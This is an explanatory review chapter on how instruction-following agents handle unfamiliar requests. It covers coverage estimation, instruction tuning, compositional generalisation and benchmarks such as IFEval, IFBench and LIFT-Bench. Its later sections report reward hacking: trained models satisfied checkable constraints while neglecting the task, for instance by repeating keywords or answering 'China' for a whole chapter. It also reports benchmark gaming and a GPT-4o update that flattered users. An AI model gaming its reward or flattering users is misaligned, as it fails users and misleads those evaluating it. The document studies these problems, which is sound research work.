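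This is reasonable evidence that a large collection of real messages contains most of what people put into smaller, curated ones. It is weaker evidence that WildChat covers what users ask for in general. WildChat is much larger than most of the other datasets, and a model trained on more text may predict better for that reason alone. The test also measures whether a model can predict the wording of a request, not whether it can carry the request out. For example, "delete the originals" and "keep the originals" are about equally predictable, but an agent that confuses them could destroy someone's work.

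WildChat's users were also an unusual group. They found the free chatbot on a website for AI developers and could use it without an account, and an automatic check flagged more than 10% of their messages as toxic. The coverage test used conversations from April to September 2023, when people mostly wanted text from a chatbot. In a sample of English conversations from the full dataset, about 62% were requests for help with writing. Developers can learn little from these conversations about how people word requests to an agent that can move their files or spend their money.

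### Common requests and rare ones

Customer-service calls give some idea of how unevenly requests are distributed. Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023), in *NATCS*, compared transcripts from five commercial call centres with several datasets of invented conversations and found that the real calls were harder to predict. After training on each dataset, a small language model had a perplexity of 15.5 on the real calls and between 4.9 and 10.4 on four older invented datasets. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Gung and colleagues also had people act out calls from instructions that encouraged changes of mind, forgotten details and small talk. These calls had a perplexity of 11.7, which was closer to that of the real calls.

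The callers' intents followed an approximately Zipfian distribution, in which the second most common intent occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third most common about a third as often, and so on. If a company's callers had 1,000 different intents in these proportions, the ten most common would account for 39% of calls and the hundred most common for 69%. The rarest intent would be absent from about seven out of eight random samples of 1,000 calls.

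When some requests are much more common than others, a small dataset can cover the most common ones, which may be enough for a respectable average score. After that, most new examples repeat what the dataset already contains. Each missing request is so rare that the developer is unlikely to find it, but together the missing requests can still make up a large share of what users ask.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

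It may seem impossible to say how much a dataset has missed without seeing the missing requests. But the dataset itself contains a useful clue, which is how many requests appear in it exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for using this clue in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a sample contains *N* requests, and *N*<sub>1</sub> forms of request occur in it exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

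chance that the next request has a new form ≈ *N*<sub>1</sub> / *N*

This works because the next request can be treated as the last one in a sample of *N* + 1. It is new if its form occurs only once in that larger sample. If the order of the requests is random, each is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one is new is the expected number of forms that occur once in the larger sample, divided by *N* + 1. When *N* is large, adding one request hardly changes either number, so the developer can use *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N* from the existing sample.

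Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 requests, and 3,500 of them have a form that occurs only once. The chance that the next request has a new form is then about 3,500 / 10,000, or 35%. The number of forms not yet seen is still unknown, and might be a few thousand or many millions.

Collecting more data may reduce the estimate only slowly. If the developer logs another 10,000 requests, some of the old one-off requests will occur again, but many new ones will appear. If there were then 6,000 one-off forms among the 20,000 requests, doubling the dataset would have cut the estimate by one-seventh, from 35% to 30%.

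The estimate also assumes that the next request comes from the same source as the others and that the order of requests carries no information. Real logs often break these assumptions because people repeat themselves. If 100 office workers each have a different daily task for an agent and each request it 100 times in the same words, the log contains 10,000 requests. None of them occurs only once, so the estimate is zero. But the next worker to join the office will probably want something new.

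To correct this, the developer can count by user, dividing the number of forms that only one worker has used by the number of workers. The result estimates how many new forms the next worker will bring, here 100 / 100, or one. The correction matters especially for agents because their users may settle into private names and routines. A log can then suggest that an agent has seen nearly everything its present users will ask, yet provide little information about what the next user will ask.

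### What counts as the same request

All of these estimates depend on which requests count as having the same form. In the log of 10,000 requests, perhaps 3,500 texts occur once, which gives an estimate that 35% of requests are new. If the developer ignores capital letters, punctuation and spelling errors, the number might fall to 2,600, and the estimate to 26%. If the developer groups requests by intent, so that "trash the old drafts" counts as a repeat of "delete the old drafts", the number might be 400, and the estimate 4%.

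The right way to group requests depends on what the agent can already do. If it handles spelling errors perfectly, the developer can safely group a misspelled copy of a familiar request with the original. But broad groups can hide important differences. "Delete the blurred photos" and "delete the blurred photos, unless they're the only ones of Grandma" might both go under "delete photos". The second request would then count as familiar, although an agent that treated it like the first could delete the only photos of someone's grandmother.

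Counting exact texts can also make requests look more familiar than they are, since each "do the same for the other two" in a log may be a different request. To estimate how often an agent will face a new task, a developer would have to count two requests as the same form only if their relevant context also matches, which will usually make far more requests unique.

New wording does not always make an agent fail. An old command system failed on every word missing from its list, so its failure rate was at least the share of new words. An agent that generalises can do much better. If 35% of requests are new, and the agent fails on 10% of those and 2% of familiar ones, its overall failure rate is 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.048, or 4.8%. A system that failed on every new request but did equally well on familiar ones would fail 36.3% of the time.

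In this example, collecting enough data to halve the share of new requests would reduce the overall failure rate to 3.4%. Halving the agent's failure rate on new requests instead would reduce the overall rate to about 3.1%. Since the share of new requests tends to fall slowly as a dataset grows, improving generalisation may well take less effort than collecting more data.

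## How training on some instructions carries over to others

Training an agent to sort photographs by date may also make it better at sorting invoices by client, partly because of pretraining. Pretraining data already includes text about invoices, clients and folders, so training on photographs may only need to teach the model to carry out requests. This probably explains why InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in languages that were very rare in its tuning data.

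If the training instructions vary, the agent cannot ignore them, and it may learn parts such as "by date" and "by client" that it can recombine. A developer can also reward the agent for meeting constraints that a program or another model checks, which may make it more careful about constraints it has never seen.

### Early instruction tuning

In 2021, two research teams tested whether instruction tuning carries over to new kinds of task. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues used a 137-billion-parameter Google model. They rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and sorted them by type of task, such as translation or judging whether a review is positive. To test the model on one type, they trained it on the others. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in its prompt.

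Training on more groups of tasks improved FLAN's results on held-out tasks. But the same tuning worsened held-out results for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. Sanh, Webson and colleagues had more success with a fairly small model, the 11-billion-parameter T0, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. T0 started from a different kind of pretrained model and learned from prompts written by many contributors. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

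Researchers had built most of these training tasks to test language software, with short answers that are easy to mark. Customers tend to ask for other things. When raters compared responses to customers' prompts, they preferred InstructGPT's to those from versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI's researchers had tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

Writing instructions by hand is slow, so in *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a language model write them. They showed GPT-3 a few examples at a time from a pool that began with 175 human-written tasks, asked for new ones, and discarded any that were too similar to the rest. Training GPT-3 on the resulting 52,000 instructions raised its score on held-out tasks by 33 points, even though nearly half of the generated examples in a sample contained some error. Alpaca used the same method with a stronger model generating the instructions.

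Developers have since added these methods to longer series of training stages, such as Olmo 3's. Language models still generate much of the training material, often including the instructions and the checks that determine rewards.

### Varying the instructions in a controlled experiment

FLAN's results suggest that variety helps, but real datasets also differ in topic, quality and difficulty, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoids this problem by reducing each instruction to a rule for replacing letters. The model receives a rule and a string, and must replace the first match. Given the rule "iss → art" and the string "mississippi", the correct output is "martissippi".

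They trained small neural networks from scratch, so the networks had no knowledge of language to draw on. Each training set had the same budget of a million examples, which the researchers divided between the number of rules, *I*, and the number of strings for each rule, *S*:

*I* × *S* = 1,000,000

With one million training examples, the researchers could train a network on 100 rules with 10,000 strings each, or on 100,000 rules with only 10 strings each. They then tested it on 100,000 examples whose rules were all new.

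Networks trained on 1,000 or more rules always learned to apply new ones, even with only a handful of examples per rule, while networks trained on fewer than 300 never did, even with thousands of examples per rule. Accuracy jumped at around 400 rules.

One plausible explanation is that a network can learn a few hundred rules separately, and does so because its training doesn't penalise this. With a thousand rules, it may be easier to learn the general procedure of finding a rule's first pattern in the string and replacing it with the second. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain their results.

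They also tried a version in which some rules did not apply. For example, the rule "iss → art" has no match in "canada", so the correct response is to copy the string unchanged. Networks trained on few rules copied every string, whether or not the rule applied. A calculation in a companion paper, Zhang, Wang and Charton's *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), helps to explain this. If a set of 100,000 examples has 100 rules, and copying is correct in 10% of cases, the network sees 10,000 examples of copying but only 900 of each replacement. Copying everything is therefore the easiest behaviour to learn, and a network that does so would appear partly successful on a test in which many rules do not apply.

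Real training sets contain more examples of some instructions than of others. When the researchers distributed the million examples unevenly over 1,000 rules, accuracy on new rules fell sharply, probably because many rules had so few examples that the network was in effect training on fewer than 500 rules. With 10,000 rules or more, the uneven distribution did little harm. A developer whose data is skewed, as customer-service calls are, may therefore need many more kinds of instruction than one whose data is evenly distributed.

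### When many instructions are too alike

Training on many rules did not help if the rules were too similar. Zhang and colleagues built three families of patterned rules, which repeated each letter ("aaabbbccc"), repeated a block of letters ("abcabc"), or mirrored the block ("abccba"). They trained networks on strongly patterned rules and tested them on rules with weaker patterns or none.

Networks trained on any one family scored zero on these tests, and mixing the first two families did not help. Only networks trained on all three learned to handle the freer rules. Even then, 500 rules were too few, while 5,000 gave high accuracy. By analogy, an agent trained on thousands of ways to sort files might still fail when asked to merge two files.

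Varying the training strings also helped. In one test, the pattern to be replaced could occur anywhere from 1 to 20 times in a string. A network trained on 1,000 rules got 41% right when its training strings contained the pattern only once, and 94% when they contained it 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. With 500 rules, the more varied strings raised accuracy from zero to 62%, but with 200 rules they made no difference. Varied material can therefore partly make up for a lack of variety in the instructions.

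### From letters to ordinary requests

A developer can't use these experiments to work out how many English instructions are enough. Every rule calls for the same operation, so learning a new rule is more like learning "sort by client" after "sort by date" than learning a new kind of task. A letter rule also has only one correct result, and its meaning never depends on the user. The networks had to learn everything from their training set, whereas a pretrained model may need far fewer instructions because it has already learned what most of the words mean.

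The experiments with letter rules can show cause and effect. The researchers changed the number of rules while keeping the number of examples fixed, and they used no pretraining, so no test rule could have leaked in that way. Few experiments on ordinary language can rule out so many other explanations.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether variety also helps pretrained models. Most of these models can already replace strings, so the researchers gave Llama-2 7B a harder task. It had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting each letter a given number of places through the alphabet. If the new word is "dog" and the shift is one, the model should write "eph". After training on few instructions, the model left sentences unchanged when the word to be replaced was absent, but it could not replace and encrypt the word when it was present. It improved as the number of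 different instructions rose.

The same team tested more realistic data in *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024). A model trained only on 20,000 maths, coding and logic problems scored 25.3 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow constraints that a program can check. Increasing the training set to 80,000 problems did not improve the score, which was 24.7. But replacing half of the original 20,000 problems with general instructions from the OpenOrca dataset raised the score to 43.9.

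This gain could come from the variety of the training data or from its similarity to the test, since general instructions are more like IFEval's prompts than maths problems are. The letter experiments avoid this problem because their training and test rules come from the same source.

A coding experiment by Zhang and colleagues is less open to this objection, because the added data was further from the test. They trained a code-writing model on 18,000 coding examples and 2,000 general instructions. It averaged 67.1% on standard coding tests, compared with 64.2% when trained on 20,000 coding examples and 66.4% when trained on 75,000. The lead over the largest set is small, and the researchers tried several mixtures, so some of it may be luck. Too much general data also lowered the average, which fell to 64.5% when 5,000 of the 20,000 examples were general instructions.

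### Recombining known parts

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can recombine familiar parts in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), which introduced a dataset of about 20,000 commands called SCAN. Each command corresponds to a sequence of actions, and a few rules determine which. For example, "jump twice after walk left" breaks down as follows:

- "walk left" means turn left, then walk.
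- "jump twice" means jump, then jump again.
- "after" means that the second part comes first.

The correct sequence is therefore turn left, walk, jump, jump.

When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. In another test, the networks saw "jump" on its own many times during training, and other verbs in every kind of combination, but never "jump" in a combination. A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the networks got barely 1% of the new combinations right. They also did badly on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

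The network that scored 99.8% on the random split had learned something about combinations, but it hadn't learned that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", because nothing in its training required it to. A robot has the same problem if it learns "red cup" as the name of one thing. The network's results also show how much a held-out test depends on which examples the tester holds out.

Researchers later found ways around the failure. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small tasks and changed the meanings of the words from one task to the next. Memorising what "jump" meant was useless, so the network had to work out its meaning from a few examples and combine it with the other words. Its error rate on the jump test was below 1%, but it still failed completely on the longer sequences.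 Both this method and the letter experiments make individual meanings too changeable or too numerous to memorise.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) also solved the longer sequences, using a large pretrained model. Their prompt gave 14 examples of how to split a command into simpler ones and solve those first. With it, the model got at least 99% right, compared with 16% when the prompt only demonstrated step-by-step reasoning. Both prompts were tested on the same model, so the difference between them is hard to explain by pretraining, although the model may have seen parts of SCAN, which had been public for years.

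More recent results suggest that special methods may not always be necessary. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that standard networks learn to recombine parts if the networks and the training data are large enough and the training examples cover the range of possible tasks well. The paper also proves that the number of neurons needed to represent such a family of tasks grows only in proportion to the number of parts, although the number of combinations grows much faster. This proof shows that a suitable network exists, but does not guarantee that training will find it.

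Generalisation may also depend on the kind of training. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a language model a set of invented operations on strings, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one operation to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practised and to chain more than two operations. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect. If this holds for ordinary requests, an agent that has practised two-step instructions under reinforcement learning might manage longer ones. But ordinary steps interact in ways that the invented operations don't. For example, an agent that renames a folder has to remember the new name in the next step.

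### Rewards for meeting constraints

When a program checks the constraints in reinforcement learning, the constraints have to be simple, such as a ban on commas. The IFBench experiments found that a model trained this way may become good at those constraints and little else. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) instead used criteria written by experts. Each of their 1,000 training prompts is a realistic task, such as writing a business document or planning a schedule under several restrictions, and comes with 10 to 40 criteria for a good response.

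The experts were supposed to base their criteria on the user's intent rather than the literal words of the request. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A criterion based only on the words "improve my Spanish" might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Training on that criterion would teach the model to ignore the evidence that the user is already fluent.

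A language model judged whether each response met each criterion, so the experts also had to check that the model interpreted the criteria correctly. For example, one criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the model flagged "his heart", so the expert had to define what counts as alliteration in a poem.

The reward was the share of criteria that a response met:

reward = criteria met / total criteria

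A response that met 28 out of 30 criteria earned 0.93, and one that met 15 earned 0.5. If the reward had depended on meeting all 30, both would have earned nothing, and the model could not have learned that the first was better.

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 of the prompts and kept the rest for testing. The share of criteria it met on the held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% of a model about 60 times larger without this training. Qwen3-4B also improved on two tests by other authors, by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge.

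Every training prompt was a single message, but the model also improved on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations. Its score for continuing to follow earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of twenty requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several messages, but they have not tested this explanation.

Readers have reason to be cautious about the size of these gains. They come from a single training run, and another might have given different numbers. Mehta and colleagues also work at Surge AI, which created the dataset and supplies training data to other developers. They did not train the same model on similar prompts with cheaper, machine-written criteria, so the results do not show how much the experts contributed. A model that meets 73.4% of criteria will still usually fail at least one criterion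 in a prompt. If failures were independent, it would meet all 19 criteria of a typical prompt about 0.3% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because failures tend to cluster.

The same approach seems to work for agents that use software tools. Mehta and colleagues report that training a larger model, GLM 4.6, in a simulated customer-support department raised its success rate on held-out tasks in that department from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its success rate also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a test whose tasks include marking coursework and synchronising databases. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new tasks, although the trained agent still failed about three-quarters of the Toolathlon tasks.

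### Training without human labels

Expert criteria are expensive, so in *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) derived the training signal from the instructions themselves. They had GPT-4o add as many as five constraints to each of about 3,000 simple requests. A program checked the constraints it could, such as a required format, and a separate reward model judged vaguer ones, such as tone.

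To train the reward model without human labels, the researchers added the constraints one at a time. Suppose the request is for a poem about a cat, and the next constraint is that it should sound angry. The language model writes one poem before seeing this constraint and one after. The researchers label the second poem as meeting the constraint and the first as failing it. These labels will sometimes be wrong. For example, if the poem must be suitable for children, the first version may well have met that constraint by accident. But training on human labels instead raised the reward model's accuracy only from 85.3% to 86.1%, so the errors had little effect on accuracy.

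The training raised the IFEval scores of all eight language models that Ren and colleagues tried, by an average of 10.1 points. IFEval's constraints were similar to those in training. Gains were smaller on tests with different kinds of constraint. They averaged 2.8 points on AgentIF, which uses long instructions from real agent applications, and 3.6 on MultiChallenge. One model got slightly worse on AgentIF, and another fell from 7.6 to 7.1 on a writing test. The tests differ in difficulty, so the averages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of what the models learned was specific to the constraints they had practised.

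Scores on some benchmarks of general ability also fell, even though Ren and colleagues had included more than 6,000 maths and science questions in the training to prevent this. They explain that instruction following and general reasoning are distinct abilities, and that training one often weakens the other. A developer who tested only instruction following would miss this decline.

In one example from the study, a model was asked for a poem with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Before training, it listed all of these constraints in its reasoning, then wrote 15 sentences with many commas and no title. After training, it met all three constraints. This suggests that, at least in this case, the model already understood the request and training helped it act on that understanding.

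### Learning from users after release

All of this training happens before people use an agent. Continuing to learn during use would expose the agent to requests that nobody thought to include. Suhr and Artzi tested this in 2023 in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, using a game in which two players move through a simulated 3D world to collect sets of matching cards. A person led the game and typed instructions for the agent to follow. While the agent moved, the person could press one button to approve of its actions and another to disapprove.

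The researchers turned these signals into rewards of +1 and −1 for individual actions, allowing 0.2 seconds for the person's reaction time. Many actions received no signal, since people often wait to see where the agent is going. If a reward arrived within eight actions of one that had none, they usually applied it to that action as well. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63.1% to 82.2%. About 7% of the rewards were wrong.

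The researchers first trained the agent on games between two people. After each round of play, they retrained it on all the data so far and released it again. Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%.

Some of this gain came from the users, who were also learning. To separate the two effects, Suhr and Artzi reran the first agent alongside the last one, without telling people which they were playing with. The first agent now got 70.4% right, although it had not changed, and the last got 83.6%. The fairest estimate of the agent's own improvement is therefore 13.2 points.

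Users adapted partly by making easier requests. The share of instructions that mentioned several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, probably because players had found that the agent often got such instructions wrong. With any agent that learns in use, people may stop asking for what it does badly. The agent then gets less practice at those requests, and its rising success rate hides the weakness.

Learning from disapproval was useful. In a second experiment, an agent that learned only from approval reached 76.8% accuracy by the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for one that learned from both. Another agent started with about a quarter of the usual training data and improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but users gave positive ratings to only 2% of its first-round games. Such a poor start would hardly be acceptable in an agent that can delete files.

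Feedback in ordinary conversation is harder to use because most people do not rate responses with a button. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, users retried a request and gave some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

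They used these follow-ups to create training pairs. A model rewrote its earlier answer in light of the user's complaint, and training made the rewritten answer more likely and the original less likely. The training also used a summary of each user's preferences. On conversations with held-out users, a judge model chose the original Llama-3.1 8B's answers over ChatGPT's recorded answers 32.5% of the time, and the trained version's answers 52.0% of the time. Ten people also compared the trained version with the original and preferred the trained version in 72.6% of cases.

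Most of the gain depended on filtering out poor feedback, such as feedback that was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier requests. Scores rose by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on standard tests with filtering, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. The method also introduced noise. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in the conversations with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint might refer to a fault that the new answer did not have.

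Both the quality of users' feedback and the variety of users mattered. Training on conversations with 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 people. This is consistent with the letter experiments, in which the variety of rules mattered.

However, filtering can discard valid requests that are unusual. Jin and colleagues used another model's judgement of which answers are better to filter out noise, including feedback at odds with common expectations. If a wedding photographer tells an agent to keep every blurred frame, a filter trained on most people's preferences might discard the correction, and the agent would go on deleting those frames.

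Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed set of past conversations. A company that learns from its current users faces a further problem, because people may approve of answers that do not serve them well. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

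## Testing agents on new kinds of instruction

Designing a held-out test means choosing what to keep out of training. Google's researchers kept out whole types of task when they tested FLAN, while Lake and Baroni kept out combinations, such as "jump twice", and longer sequences. A tester can also keep out types of constraint. For example, an agent trained on word limits and required titles might be tested on a ban on using any word twice.

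The tester also has to check that no test material appears in the training data. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) generated writing tasks from a list of Wikipedia topics and assigned each topic to training or testing by a fixed calculation on its identifier. Each topic therefore had the same assignment in all ten versions of their dataset, and they confirmed that the training and test sets shared no topics. Overlap between constraints is harder to notice, because two constraints with different names can impose the same requirement.

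A public test also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train on it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs independent tests of AI models, announced in September that its overall index would give more weight to held-out test sets "to prevent gaming". But when questions are kept private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

### Scoring by program, rubric or judging model

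Suppose a user asks for a party invitation of under 100 words that mentions parking and sounds warm. A short program can count the words and search for "parking", although the search would miss "leave your car behind the church". No simple program can detect warmth, so a person or a judging model, which is a language model that assesses responses, has to check for it.

A rubric splits a request into separate criteria, as the experts did for ComplexConstraints. Without one, a judging model has to give a single overall verdict, and it might pass a charming 140-word invitation even though the request set a lower word limit.

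A program that checks responses gives the same result every time but can be too literal. If a response opens with "Sure, here's your invitation!", it may fail a check on its first word even though the user would be happy with it. Testers therefore often report two scores. Strict accuracy applies the check to the response as written. Loose accuracy also counts responses that pass after the first line, last line or some formatting marks are removed.

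### From IFEval to IFBench

IFEval, the older standard, appeared in 2023. Its 541 prompts each contain one to three constraints, from 25 types that a program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear at least five times. The wording of the prompts is fixed, a limitation that a later version, IFEval++, addresses.

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argued that most models had overfitted to the benchmark's 25 types of constraint. Developers commonly reported IFEval scores, and many generated training data to improve them. For example, the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes making such data from IFEval's list of constraints.

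Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to see how models handle constraints they have not practised. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, some suggested by people who use language models and others written to cover skills such as counting and copying. The researchers added most of the constraints to real messages from WildChat that its public release had left out, so both the message and the constraint should be new to a model. Annotators checked that each pair made sense together. The constraints fall into seven categories:

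| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Use at least a given number of different conjunctions |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question |
| Words | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Copy | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and do not answer it |
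| Custom | Count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7 |

In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Overfitting probably explains only part of this gap, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints. Starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet is harder than keeping to a sentence limit, even for someone who has practised neither. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, a tester would need new constraints about as hard as the old ones.

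The best models now do much better. In autumn 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, at 83.3%. An earlier Grok model and MiniMax-M3 followed, both at 82.9%.

Other strong models score much lower. Ai2, which created IFBench, reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability at the time. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. If he is right, a developer can't infer from a model's general ability that it will follow an unusual constraint. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025 and some developers may have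 trained their models on similar ones.

### Training on more kinds of constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues also studied which training helps models follow unseen constraints. They wrote 29 more types of constraint for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with the 25 in IFEval. They added these constraints to ordinary requests and trained models by reinforcement learning. A program checked which constraints each response met, and the model received a reward for each one.

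Training on several constraints at once helped. Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better than those trained on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts contain at most three and IFBench's at most two. A larger variety of constraint types also helped, but adding more of IFEval's types to IFTrain's mainly improved scores on IFEval, with less effect on IFBench.

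Models can also do worse on a familiar constraint when it comes with an unfamiliar number. In one experiment, the training prompts might set a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts a maximum of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

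The researchers also removed whole categories of constraint from training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores most, while removing format constraints made almost no difference. The model had less to learn about format because it already scored 94.2% on IFEval's format constraints before this training, compared with 68.6% on length constraints.

With the full training, a version of Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Some of the IFBench gain may come from overlap between the training and test constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues state that none of IFTrain's constraints are in the test, but both of their published lists include placing a keyword at a specified word position in a specified sentence. Other constraints are closely related. For example, one in IFTrain requires a palindrome and one in IFBench requires at least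 ten.

Another experiment compared reinforcement learning with training on pairs of better and worse answers, using the same prompts. Reinforcement learning was ten points ahead on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints (89.7% against 79.7%), but only 1.3 points ahead on IFBench, which tests new ones (30.6% against 29.3%). A developer who looked only at IFEval would have greatly overestimated its advantage on new constraints.

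The researchers also gave the same kind of training to base models, with a prompt that told them to reason before answering. Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7% on IFBench this way, compared with 45.9% for a version that had already had instruction training. The two differed in both starting model and prompt format, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

### Meeting the constraints but neglecting the task

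A program that checks only constraints will reward a useless response that meets them. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a prompt that asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, some highlighting and several unrelated keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model they had trained repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never did the calculation.

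To discourage this, they added a second reward from a model that scores general quality. If *V* is the reward for meeting constraints and *S* is the quality score, the final reward *F* is

*F* = *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7

*F* = *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7

*F* = *V* if *V* ≤ 0

A response that meets its constraints therefore earns 1.5 points more if it also seems good. The next table compares the results, with AlpacaEval 2 as a measure of general response quality.

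| Tülu 3 version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The second reward restored most of the lost quality. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting drop in instruction following as slight, but on IFBench the model lost about three-quarters of its gain. The scores come from 1,100 training steps, so longer training might have recovered some of that loss.

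Goldstein and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. The median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward.

### Limiting constraints to sections of a document

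LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues released in October 2026, makes this shortcut less rewarding by testing the task as well as the constraints. Most of its 784 tasks give the model a topic, an outline and separate constraints for individual sections. In an article about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the section on history has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. Programs check the language and the word count. A judging model checks the content. It is given only the relevant section, so it does not have to search a long document.

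For tasks with an outline, the score is

score = 0.1 × share of structure constraints met + 0.9 × share of other constraints met

Goldstein and colleagues claim that a response scores close to zero if it meets every formatting constraint without forming a meaningful document, but their formula does not support this. Suppose a model copies the outline and fills it with empty sentences that pass all the programs' checks but none of the judge's. If programs can check half of the other constraints, the response scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. That is well short of full marks, but a model in training could still learn to satisfy the program-checked constraints first.

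The researchers tested 17 models. On tasks with an outline, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, 0.95. The much smaller GPT-5 nano averaged 0.59. On short documents, its score fell from 0.71 with the fewest constraints to 0.47 with the most, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. When the researchers added constraints to other sections, GPT-5 nano's score on a given section also fell by about 5.5% at each step up in difficulty, while Kimi K3's hardly changed.

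LIFT-Bench also includes tasks without an outline, in which every constraint applies to the whole response, as in IFEval. These contain far fewer constraints, but GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.71 on them and Kimi K3 0.84. Among tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one model still did significantly worse without an outline. This may be because a rule such as "write in capitals" is easier to break somewhere in a whole document than in a single section. The finding suggests that users may get better responses by saying which part of a document each requirement applies to.

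Goldstein and colleagues then compared training on IFTrain with training on LIFT-Train, whose tasks come from the same generator as LIFT-Bench. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores after 180 steps. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are external benchmarks that use models as judges.

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
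| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

LIFT-Train avoided the collapse into very short answers. A version without outlines, which was more like IFTrain, also avoided it. The content requirements are therefore a plausible reason, although the topics also differed. The evidence for generalisation is much weaker, because LIFT-Train nearly doubled the score on its own benchmark but added less than one point on either outside test, which could easily be chance. Each kind of training mostly improved the model's scores on tests that resembled that training.

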